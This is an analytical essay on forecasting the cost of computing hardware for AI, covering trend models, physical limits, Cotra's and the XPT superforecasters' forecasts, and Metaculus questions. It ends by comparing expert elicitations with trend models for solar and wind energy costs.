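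The timing of the jumps is hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong compared forecasts based only on the past record of the best products with forecasts that also used 20 indicators of the product mix, competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on offer. Across 204 specifications, the extra indicators did not improve the forecasts. Their data did not include prices or sales volumes, which might have helped.

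### Wright's law

Wright's law ties cost to production experience instead of the calendar. It dates from a 1936 study of aircraft and holds that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative output

Under an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that ω is −0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%. For transistors, they estimate that ω is −0.85, a 44% cut.

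Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, nearly the same set as in the earlier study. They applied Wright's law using the actual figures for future output, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate than the random walk with drift, which uses past costs alone.

The two methods perform alike because output usually grows at a fairly steady rate. If log cumulative output rises by r each year, Wright's law predicts that log cost changes by ω × r each year, which is a constant drift. For solar panels, ω × r is −0.1209, and the drift estimated directly from costs is −0.1213. Annual output fluctuates, but adding it up over time smooths out much of the fluctuation. The two methods give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes a lot, which happened for few technologies in the data.

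For AI chips, Wright's law could give a different forecast from the past trend, because growth in output could easily slow after the current boom. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at the same pace and price-performance improves by 49% a year, then ω is about −0.44 and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of computing by 26%, close to the figure for solar panels. If output growth then fell to 1.5 times a year, Wright's law would predict price-performance gains of 19% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing, instead of the 7.4 times expected if the 49% trend continued.

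This calculation has a serious weakness. The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent multiplied by performance per dollar. Better chips therefore raise both performance per dollar and the computing power sold, so the two would be correlated even if experience had no effect on cost. Counting chips instead would avoid this overlap, and the database of estimated sales on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page could supply the counts. But an old chip and a new one are hardly the same product. It is also unclear where to start counting, since AI chips benefit from decades of experience with other processors. Lafond and colleagues estimated the output before their records began by dividing the first year's output by its growth rate. For AI chips, that method would leave out most of this earlier experience.

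The short record does not show a close link between output and price either. Computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than in any year since, yet performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024. A lag of a year or two could explain this. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people buy more computing when it gets cheaper. Anyone who uses Wright's law to argue that buying more chips will lower their price would have to rule out this reverse effect, and would still need a forecast of future output.

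### Exponential or faster?

Every method so far assumes a constant average growth rate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), argues that the rate itself has been rising for over a century. The post uses a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that runs from early calculating machines to modern chips, and adds a graphics card from 2023. Continuing the recent exponential trend gave about 10 times more performance per dollar by 2030, while a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, and had reached 0.93 years in 2023, gave about 1,000 times more.

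The argument for the steeper curve is that any one technology starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so a trend fitted to a decade or two of GPU data misses the technology that will replace GPUs. According to the author, ten-year exponential forecasts made at any time in the past century would have been too low. Farmer and Lafond provide some support for this by citing two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods. They suggest that a constant rate of improvement may hold only for 50 years or less.

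The author fitted the curve to Kurzweil's by eye, and commenters asked for a theoretical reason for its shape and for a test on past data. One of them, a former chip designer, noted that a hundredfold gain in performance per dollar took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. Annual growth therefore slowed from 115% to 67% and then to 52%, rather than accelerating. The author replied that prices could fall quickly even if chips improved slowly. Another commenter pointed to reports that NVIDIA's profit margins were 80% to 90% of the sale price. Cutting these margins could bring a one-time price drop that makes chips up to ten times cheaper.

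The record since 2023 fits the exponential much better than the steeper curve. The exponential's tenfold gain over seven years means 39% a year, or a factor of 1.9 in two years. The steeper curve implies a factor of at least 4.4 in two years, since its doubling time starts at 0.93 years and only gets shorter. In Epoch AI's data, the gain between chips bought in 2023 and those bought in 2025 was a factor of 2.35. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI averages over everything buyers spent, while the post looks at individual chips that offer good value.

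Two years of data are too few to settle whether the steeper curve is right. The actual gain is 2.3 standard deviations below that curve if K = 0.20, but only 1.4 below if K = 0.32. Still, reaching 1,000 times by 2030 would now require growth by a factor of about 3.4 every year, well above even the factor of 1.91 (a 91% gain) in 2025.

### Physical ceilings

Trends in chips can't continue forever, because transistors can't become smaller than atoms. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) builds this limit into a forecast. From data on 1,948 GPUs, it estimates how a GPU's speed depends on the size of its transistors and on its number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel. It then extends the past trends in both until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size that the model draws at random for each run, with a minimum of about 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than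 the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors, which also has a limit.

In the middle scenario, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and GPU performance stops improving around 2033. The full range for the end of progress is 2027 to 2035, with GPUs reaching 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s. These dates depend heavily on which GPUs the trend is based on. When Epoch AI fitted the model to typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, the middle estimate moved from 2033 to 2039, although the physical limits were the same.

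This ceiling is less relevant to AI chips than it looks, because it applies to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the model leaves out Tensor Cores and chips stacked in layers. The H100 already reaches 6.7e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ceiling allows a further gain of only 1.5 to 15 times.

The forecast is also about speed, not price. The researchers originally wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate. Their rough conversion, which assumes constant prices and three years of use, puts the ceiling at 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar. This appears to be a mistake, because three years at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP for the whole GPU, which still has to be divided by the GPU's price.

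*GATE* uses a gradual slowdown instead of a sudden stop. It multiplies the growth rate that hardware would otherwise have by

(log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H0)

where H is again the yearly computation per dollar of hardware, H0 is its starting value and Hmax is the ceiling. The factor is 1 at the start and falls to zero at the ceiling. The default values are 1e18 for H0 and 1e23 for Hmax, so growth has slowed to half its original rate by the time hardware is about 300 times better.

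The default ceiling is based on energy use. The most efficient conventional chip physically possible might perform 5e15 operations per joule, and if electricity fell to a tenth of its current price, a dollar would buy 3.6e8 joules. Multiplying the two and spreading the result over ten years of use gives about 1e23. However, the efficiency figure is for 4-bit numbers, and the starting value is based on the H100's 16-bit speed. The same appendix gives an efficiency of 3e14 for 16 bits, which would lower the ceiling to about 1e22, well within the range of 1e21 to 1e25 that *GATE* allows.

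The table shows what these ceilings do to the example with a drift of 0.40, if nothing else changes the growth rate.

| Ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 times | 3,000 times |
| 1e25 | 6.6 times | 550 times |
| 1e23 | 6.3 times | 320 times |
| 1e21 | 5.7 times | 110 times |

Over five years, even the lowest ceiling reduces the gain by less than a quarter, which is small compared with the range of 2.7 to 20 times that random shocks produce. Over 20 years, the same ceiling reduces the gain by a factor of 26.

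## What have forecasters predicted for hardware prices, and how close were they?

Much of the error in past forecasts came from using the wrong starting price, which can change a forecast for the next five years substantially. Physical limits make little difference over that period.

The best-known of these forecasts is an input to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when somebody could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore had to forecast how much computation a dollar would buy.

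### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra forecast that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, which implies a starting value of 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, two halvings earlier. Cotra based the starting value on renting NVIDIA's V100 chip for about $1 an hour and running it at a third of its peak speed, according to reasoning quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023).

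Cotra's halving time was a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster, older one. From 2008 to 2018, price-performance had doubled about every 3.5 years, a slow rate that she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to assume that the slow rate would hold for several more decades. A technical adviser also told her that NVIDIA's new A100 improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

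She also expected some one-off gains. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost, and she thought reducing this share could cut total costs by a factor of about three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could add a factor of two. In the longer run, she thought new kinds of hardware might bring further gains, especially optical computing, which calculates with light.

In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8e18, 9.5 times the original, citing three reasons. The A100, which went on sale just after she published, was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used. Engineers had also learned to run chips at about 50% of peak instead of a third. Multiplying 2.5 for each of the first two factors by 1.5 for the last gives 9.4, which is close to the 9.5-fold increase.

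All three corrections concern the starting point, and none implies that prices will fall faster. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a 9.5-fold correction equals about eight years of progress. In her 2020 report, Cotra called the hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She also considered them plausible only until about 2040.

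The accuracy of her forecast depends on which buyer it is about. The table applies her two sets of assumptions to actual rents, using peak 16-bit speeds of 1e15 FLOP/s for the H100 and 2.3e15 for the B200. The H100 rent is for a one-year contract, and the B200 rents are short-term.

| Chip and rent per hour | FLOP per dollar at full rent and one-third utilisation (2020 assumptions) | FLOP per dollar at rent divided by 2.5 and 50% utilisation (2022 assumptions) |
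|---|---|---|
| H100 at $1.70, October 2025 | 7.1e17 | 2.6e18 |
| B200 at $2.31, early March 2026 | 1.2e18 | 4.5e18 |
| B200 at $4.95, late April 2026 | 5.6e17 | 2.1e18 |
| Cotra's forecast for 2025 | 4e17 | 3.8e18 |

Judged on its own assumptions, the 2020 forecast was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 3. That is respectable for a five-year forecast of a volatile price, and much better than the 9.5-fold revision suggests. Two of the three corrections changed the assumptions about who was buying the chips and how well buyers used them, so those corrections are weak evidence that the forecaster misjudged the technology.

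The 2022 forecast also looks close, but its assumptions are doubtful for 2025. Dividing the H100's rent by 2.5 gives $0.68 an hour, less than the $0.74 an hour that an owner pays for the chip alone over four years of continuous use. Utilisation of 50% is also above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training. In that range, an H100 bought for $26,000 delivers 7.3e17 to 1.7e18 FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and a building. The H100's FLOP per dollar therefore falls between Cotra's two forecasts, and the newest chips come closer to the second.

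Her halving time now seems too long, at least for the recent past. A halving time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, and the estimates most relevant to AI developers range from 41% to 49%. But the forecast covers 2025 to 2100, so a few fast years are weak evidence against it.

### Graphics cards on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines volunteers' probability forecasts, has asked about hardware prices over shorter periods. Its question *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* concerns the best GPU on sale at each of several dates. G3D Mark is a benchmark score for drawing 3D graphics, so the question is mostly about gaming cards. It tests how well people forecast GPU prices in general more than how well they forecast AI chip prices.

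For the first date, the combined forecast of 74 people had a median of 63.9 points per dollar, with half of the probability between 60.8 and 67.6. The outcome was 40.8, so the median was 57% too high and missed by more than seven times its distance from the lower quartile. For the next date, Metaculus combined the forecasts of 45 people into a median of 68.1, with half of the probability between 61.2 and 75.3. The outcome was below 40, which the forecast had given a probability of only 2%.

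The narrow ranges are the more serious failing. If the first forecast had been for one year ahead, a random walk with K = 0.32 and ten past changes would have given a standard deviation of about 0.34 in the natural logarithm. The miss of 0.45 would then have been an ordinary error of 1.3 standard deviations. The forecasters had apparently looked up the current value, expected modest progress, and set ranges that barely allowed for a rise in prices.

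On Metaculus, a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the question's range gets a baseline score of zero. The combined forecasts did worse, scoring −158.9 and −63.7. Their peer scores, which compare them with the individual forecasters, were positive, at 10.4 and 35.6. Combining the forecasts helped, but it could not remove an error that nearly all the forecasters shared.

A shortage of graphics cards could explain both misses. A card's benchmark score hardly changes after it goes on sale, so points per dollar this far below expectations likely mean that prices were high or the best-value cards were sold out. The third outcome in the series, 80.1, was at least twice the second. The end of a shortage can double performance per dollar that quickly, but technical progress seldom does. Between 2020 and 2022, gamers and cryptocurrency miners competed for too few cards, and shop prices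 rose well above list prices. If the first two outcomes date from those years, the shortage probably accounts for most of the error. Confirming this would require the model and shop price of the winning card on each date.

Even so, the shortage only partly excuses the forecasters, because they had seen demand from miners push up GPU prices in 2017. The two misses count as little more than one, since a single episode of high prices could have caused both.

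### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on short-run forecasting questions. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* explains that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team summarised its discussion in a rationale.

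Question 47 asked what 1 GFLOPS, or a billion FLOP per second, would cost on the best-value processor in wide use at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Forecasters gave their answers in 2021 dollars, based on the chip's retail price at release. For each date, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. About 31 superforecasters answered.

Hadshar, who wrote the analysis with the institute, converted the answers into FLOP per dollar to compare them with Cotra's. The last row of the table extends each halving time to 2050.

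| | Cotra, 2022 | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, cheap end | Superforecasters, expensive end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast (FLOP per dollar) | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) | 1.5e18 (2024) | 3.6e17 (2024) |
| Halving time (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Implied for 2050 (FLOP per dollar) | 3.9e21 | 5.7e19 | 1.5e21 | 4.0e18 |

The low end of the price range is the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles, and the high end is the median of their 95th percentiles. Hadshar treats this range as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. More exactly, it shows how unsure a typical forecaster was, which is the information needed to test calibration.

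The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 proved too low within a year. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated the best available price-performance at 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, six times that median and nearly three times the top of the forecasters' range. An H100 bought for $30,000 that year and run at 1e15 FLOP/s for four years gives the same figure. The bottom of the range for 2050 is slightly below 4.2e18, so a typical forecaster gave about a 5% chance that computing would cost more in 2050 than it did in 2023.

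Chance variation in the trend can't explain a sixfold error. For a two-year forecast with K = 0.32 and ten past changes, the random walk gives a standard deviation of about 0.50 in natural-log units. A sixfold error is 1.79 in those units, or 3.6 standard deviations. The forecasters' range was in the wrong place, but its width was fairly sensible by this standard. They allowed for a factor of about two either way, compared with 2.5 under the random walk.

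Part of the error may come from converting a chip's price into FLOP per dollar, which requires assuming how long the chip will run and at what fraction of its peak speed. If it runs at full speed for four years, 7e17 FLOP per dollar corresponds to $0.18 per GFLOPS. If it runs at a third of its peak speed for two years, the same figure corresponds to $0.03 per GFLOPS, which is what an H100 cost in 2023 at 16 bits. Under the second assumption, the superforecasters' price was about right for an H100, and the comparison with Epoch AI would be fair only if Epoch's estimate used the same assumption. The forecasters' comments suggest that there was a real error, but they don't establish that it was sixfold.

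### Why the superforecasters and Cotra disagreed

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 5.4 times lower than Cotra's figure for 2025. Hadshar attributes most of this gap to the type of price, since Cotra allowed for big companies' discounts and question 47 asked for retail prices. Adjusting for a discount of two to three times leaves a gap of 1.8 to 2.7 times. The extra year of progress, at Cotra's own rate, accounts for a further factor of 1.3. The remaining gap of 1.4 to 2.1 times is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

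The discount can't explain the miss against Epoch AI's estimate in the same way, unless that estimate also used prices below retail.

The difference in halving times matters more in the long run. By 2050, Cotra's forecast implies 68 times as much computation per dollar as the superforecasters' median. Hadshar gives two reasons for the difference. Cotra counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and less data movement, which had no bearing on question 47. She also gave more weight to optical computing and other new technologies.

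The teams knew about those technologies, but in their rationales they also worried about global economic decline, scarce materials, physical limits and a war over Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is located. One team argued that designers might stop raising FLOP rates and improve memory instead. Another cited a historical trend of tenfold progress every ten years, which means a halving time of three years. The median forecast was longer, at 4.1 years, so the superforecasters seem to have expected progress to slow even relative to an already cautious reading of the past.

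Experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's than superforecasters' were, by around a factor of ten across the inputs Hadshar compared. For the first hardware forecast, the whole gap was only a factor of 5.4, so the experts' advantage must come mostly from later dates or other questions. The comparison also relies on a small sample, since only 14 to 21 experts answered each question, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

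These differences have large effects on forecasts of AI itself. Cotra's model gives a probability of about 46% that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050 with her own inputs, and about 20% with the superforecasters' medians for hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Their forecast of slower growth in spending accounts for the largest part of the drop, but hardware prices also contribute substantially. The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model even with their own inputs, which give about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put that chance at 3.75%.

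### The outdated table

Some teams noticed problems with the data behind their forecasts. The description of question 47 pointed to a Wikipedia article with a table of past prices per GFLOPS. Team 337 wrote in its rationale that "many forecasters only used the outdated Wikipedia article referenced in the question description", and that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. It said that most of them therefore predicted prices worse than chips had already reached, and concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date and percentile. Team 344 also complained of "erroneous inputs", but didn't name the article.

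The table was a poor starting point, as an older copy shows. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015, later updated) reproduces the November 2017 version. The lowest price in that version was $0.03 per GFLOPS, for a home-built computer with three AMD gaming cards. That price counts 16-bit operations, and at 32 bits the same machine cost $0.054 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts checked only a few entries and had trouble verifying at least one. It also found that the list seemed to mix theoretical peak speeds with measured ones.

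This version alone would not have led anyone to expect prices that were much too high. Its lowest price matches the H100's in 2023. Prices in the list had also been falling tenfold about every five years, and extending that trend to the end of 2024 gives about $0.001 per GFLOPS, far below the H100's price. The tournament's forecasters probably saw a later version, because team 337 described the article as covering more recent GPUs. They may also have read the wrong row, mixed up precisions or expected the trend to stop. The rationale shows that people relied on the table, but not how they got their numbers from it.

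Whether this counts as anchoring depends on why they relied on it. A forecaster who reasons sensibly from a table they believe is current has bad data, and a newer table would solve the problem. In the stricter sense that psychologists study, anchoring means that a number keeps influencing an estimate even when the person has good reason to ignore it. There is a hint of this in Team 337's rationale, since the team knew about the problem and its forecast was still faulty. But its members may have noticed too late, or may not have thought one question among many was worth another round of work.

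Nobody randomly chose which forecasters were given the table, either. Those who looked no further than the link in the question were probably less interested in hardware, and might have done badly with any source. Team 344 described "a shallow pool of forecasters with limited arguments given for the estimates". Three members of team 337 apparently used better data, but they chose to do so. Without random assignment, nobody can calculate an anchoring index, which is the gap between two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the numbers they were shown.

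A proper test would randomly give half of the forecasters the old table and the other half a current one, then tell everyone which table they had and let them revise. The difference between the two groups' first forecasts would measure the effect of bad data. Any difference left after they revised would be anchoring in the stricter sense.

The episode also suggests that a shared number doesn't always make forecasters agree. Team 337 said its forecasts for 2024 should have been simple extensions of the current price, and that the difference in data quality fully explained why they diverged so widely. The old table may have brought its users' forecasts closer together, but it moved them away from those of colleagues who had looked elsewhere, which increased the spread across the whole team.

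Another possible explanation is that forecasters expected slow progress in AI generally, including its hardware. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. No outdated table is known to have caused those errors.

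The forecasters were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, though. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The error on chips therefore can't come from a simple habit of expecting prices to stay high.

The institute also found that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. On question 47, the no-change rule would have done well with the right starting price. Going by Epoch AI's 2023 estimate, someone who looked up the best chip then on sale and assumed no progress until the end of 2024 would have been closer than the superforecasters' median.

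This evidence concerns a reference value, not a target. It shows that a number in a question's description can become the main source for forecasters who are trying hard to be accurate and whom the organisers chose partly for their track record. A target in the same position would probably get as much attention, but it might not move the estimates as far, because forecasters can discount a company's goal as advertising, while a table in an encyclopaedia looks neutral.

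### When the table decides the answer

An earlier Metaculus question, *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (Anthony, 2018), asked for the lowest cost listed in a published table that year. The combined estimate from 47 forecasters was 26.5. If that is in dollars, it is close to the lowest entry in Wikipedia's table in late 2017, which works out to about $27 per trillion FLOP/s before rounding.

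A forecast so close to the last listed price could have been reasonable, even though it might look like anchoring. A table decided the outcome, so forecasters had to predict whether its editors would add a cheaper machine, which the editors might do late or not at all. Metaculus declared the result ambiguous in January 2020, a year after the question had closed, so the forecast was never scored.

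Specialists' reference values can be just as unreliable. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that GPUs cost around $3 per GFLOPS. Two years later, its estimate was 10 to 100 times lower. The group did not believe prices had fallen nearly that much and attributed the difference to error and noise, though it did not find the source of all of it. A forecaster who started from the 2015 figure would have made a larger error than the superforecasters did in 2022.

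### Forecasts that are still open

Newer forecasts on Metaculus suggest that forecasters now expect faster progress, or at least express more uncertainty. For two later dates in the series on graphics cards, the medians are 213 and 236 points per dollar, compared with the last outcome of 80.1. Half of the probability for the first date lies between 134 and 286, so the upper end is more than twice the lower. In the forecast that missed at 40.8, the upper end was only 11% higher than the lower. Some of the extra width reflects a longer horizon.

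Beside Anthony's question, Metaculus lists a combined forecast from 79 people of when one trillion FLOP/s will cost less than $1. Their forecast is May 2030, with a range from April 2027 to June 2034. The choice of numerical precision alone could account for much of that range. Zheng and colleagues' price for the B200 comes to $16 per trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. If price-performance grows by 49% a year from 2025, the 16-bit price falls to $1 in about 2032. At 4 bits the chip is roughly four times as fast, so the price starts at about $4 and falls to $1 in 2028 or 2029. A cheap gaming card could reach $1 per trillion FLOP/s sooner at either precision.

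The slowest growth among the newer forecasts is for gaming hardware. Metaculus' *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024) asks how an NVIDIA card that sells for $400 in December 2030 will compare with the RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card that scores 100 on the question's scale. The median forecast is 241, with half of the probability between 183 and 329. That implies growth of about 15% a year from July 2024, when the question opened, which is less than a third of the rate that Epoch AI measured for AI chips. The forecast is weak evidence because only six people have contributed to it. Gaming cards could also improve slowly while AI chips improve quickly, if NVIDIA puts most of its effort into AI chips.

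## Do experts or trend models forecast falling costs better?

There is too little data on AI hardware to show whether experts forecast falling costs worse than simple trend models do. Energy technology offers a better test. Solar panels and wind turbines have also become much cheaper, and researchers have run more than twenty expert elicitations on future energy costs. An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists, usually as percentiles of a future cost. Researchers can now compare some of these estimates with actual costs, and so far the trend models have been more accurate.

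### Forecasts checked against 2019 costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected 25 sets of expert cost forecasts from surveys between 2007 and 2016, along with records of actual costs. Both kinds of data existed for six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists these as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

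Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts with those of four models, each based on either the past cost trend over time or Wright's law. The forecasts started in various years, all 2009 or later, and they checked them against 2019 costs.

The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The rate differed among the four models, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a climate research centre's account of the study.

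This result alone doesn't show that the models knew more, because a wide range catches more outcomes whatever the forecaster knows. When Meng and colleagues made forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. A fairer measure is the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. For a 90% range it is

score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

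and lower is better. Suppose experts give a range of $40 to $60 and a model gives $20 to $80. If the cost turns out to be $45, the experts score 20 and the model 60. If it turns out to be $35, the experts score 120 and the model still scores 60.

The medians are more informative, since a forecaster can't improve them by widening the range. The models' medians were closer to the average 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. This is only weak evidence that the models forecast better. If experts and models were equally good, the models would still be closer for at least five of six independent technologies about 11% of the time. These six aren't independent, because onshore and offshore wind have a lot in common, as do the two electrolysis cells. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

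Both methods produced median forecasts that were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

The test may exaggerate the experts' pessimism a little, because it covers only technologies that people were building. A technology that never reached the market has no 2019 cost to compare with a forecast. If such failures could be counted, the experts would probably look less pessimistic.

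Trend models can also produce a wide range of forecasts. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, reproduce published estimates of the learning rate, the share by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. For solar panels, the estimates run from 10% to 47%. After three doublings, the lowest rate cuts costs by 27% and the highest by 85%. For onshore wind, the estimates run from −11%, which means rising costs, to 32%. *The structure of technological learning* shows that even with a fixed learning rate, projections for hydrogen equipment change materially with assumptions about how far experience in one region or design carries over to another. Trend forecasts also involve expert judgement, because the forecaster has to choose the period and the model.

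### What changes the width of experts' ranges

Experts' ranges depend partly on how researchers ask for them. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. They measured each expert's uncertainty as

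uncertainty range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / median

and used a regression to separate the effects of the survey method, the expert's background, the technology and the assumed level of public research funding.

Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider, relative to their medians, than those who answered online or by post. The extra width came from the low end. For example, if an expert's median was 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and their range was 8 to 12 cents, widening it by a third in this way would make it about 6.7 to 12 cents. Interviewers seem to have helped experts imagine more ways for a technology to succeed, but not to fail.

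The designers of the online surveys had tried hard to prevent overconfidence. In Harvard's survey on nuclear power, for example, experts gave their 10th and 90th percentiles before the median and imagined scenarios in which the true value fell outside their range. In *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, Bistline (2013) also concluded from a study of gas turbines that face-to-face interviews may be important for limiting overconfidence.

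However, the experts were not randomly assigned to interviews. Nemet and colleagues point out that people willing to make time for an interview may already have had a broader view of the uncertainty. It is also too early to compare the ranges with 2030 costs, so we don't know whether the wider ones are better calibrated. An increase of a third is modest in any case. On the same measure, the earlier five-year random-walk example for chips, with K = 0.20, has an uncertainty range of about 1.7.

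Where experts worked affected the width of their ranges less than the interview did. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts in private companies, and European experts gave ranges 12% narrower than Americans. Nuclear experts accounted for most of the first gap, and biofuel experts for most of the second. The paper is not entirely consistent about nuclear power, since a later passage describes the academics as less uncertain than their industry colleagues.

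More research funding lowered the experts' best-case cost estimates but did not consistently narrow their ranges. The experts apparently expected research to make the technologies cheaper without making future costs easier to predict.

### Wind experts in 2015 and 2020

Two large surveys on wind power, five years apart, show how experts revise their forecasts after a large error. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports the first, which asked 163 experts in 2015 about turbines onshore, fixed to the seabed offshore, and floating offshore. Both surveys used levelised cost, which is the cost of building and running a plant per unit of energy it produces.

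| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 163 | 140 |
| Expected fall, medium term | 24–30% by 2030 | 17–35% by 2035 |
| Expected fall by 2050 | 35–41% | 37–49% |
| Fall by 2050 with a 10% chance of being exceeded | Over 50% | 54–64% |
| Implied yearly fall to 2050 | 1.2–1.5% | 1.5–2.1% |

Costs fell much faster than the first group expected. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), costs by 2019 or 2020 were already below even the low estimates, which the experts had given only a 10% chance of being too high. Onshore wind's learning rate over those five years was 35% to 46%, two to four times its long-term average. Nearly every other forecast from around 2015 was also wrong.

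This miss is weaker evidence against expert forecasts than the number of experts suggests, because all 163 faced the same surprise and the costs of onshore and offshore wind fell for some of the same reasons. Berkeley Lab's list of possible causes, which it calls speculative, includes competitive auctions, larger turbines, faster industrialisation offshore, and low interest rates and materials prices. Outcomes should fall below a well-calibrated group's 10th percentile one time in ten, and this could have been one of those cases.

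*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in 2020 expected future costs to be about half of what the 2015 group had predicted. Most of this revision came from a lower starting point, because costs had fallen between the two surveys. Taking the middle of each range, the 2015 group expected costs in 2050 to be 62% of their level at the time, and the 2020 group expected 57%. That difference lowers the forecast for 2050 by only 8%. Ajeya Cotra similarly changed the starting value of her chip forecast in 2022 but kept the same halving time.

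In 2020, the experts may have been right not to assume that the rapid progress of the previous five years would continue. Their expectations for onshore wind matched the long-term learning rate, and Berkeley Lab calls the speed of those five years a historical anomaly. The larger problem was that their 2015 forecasts gave too narrow a range.

### Why experts expect slow progress

One common explanation is that experts anchor on the current cost. Gambhir and colleagues describe anchoring in elicitations as a tendency to adjust an initial view too little in response to new information. Researchers often show experts the current cost before asking about future costs. Gambhir and colleagues recommend such background material because it reduces other biases, but it also gives experts a number to anchor on.

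Another explanation is fear of looking foolish. Ajay Gambhir, a climate researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% drop in ten years, although solar power had become that much cheaper. An 80% drop in ten years is about 15% a year. If price-performance grew at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, the price of AI computing would drop 98% in ten years.

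Experts may also neglect policy and market growth, partly because of the questions they are asked. Gambhir and colleagues discuss 13 elicitation studies in which researchers asked experts how costs would change with different levels of research funding. None of the studies covered how much costs would fall if people built more of the technology. An expert who answered the questions literally could have left out one of the main causes of cheap solar and wind power.

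Experts and models both predicted costs that were too high, most likely because conditions changed after the data ended. Fear of embarrassment or difficulty imagining an 80% drop could bias experts, but neither affects a regression, which can project such a drop if the past data contain one. The change in conditions doesn't explain why the experts' error was larger than the models'.

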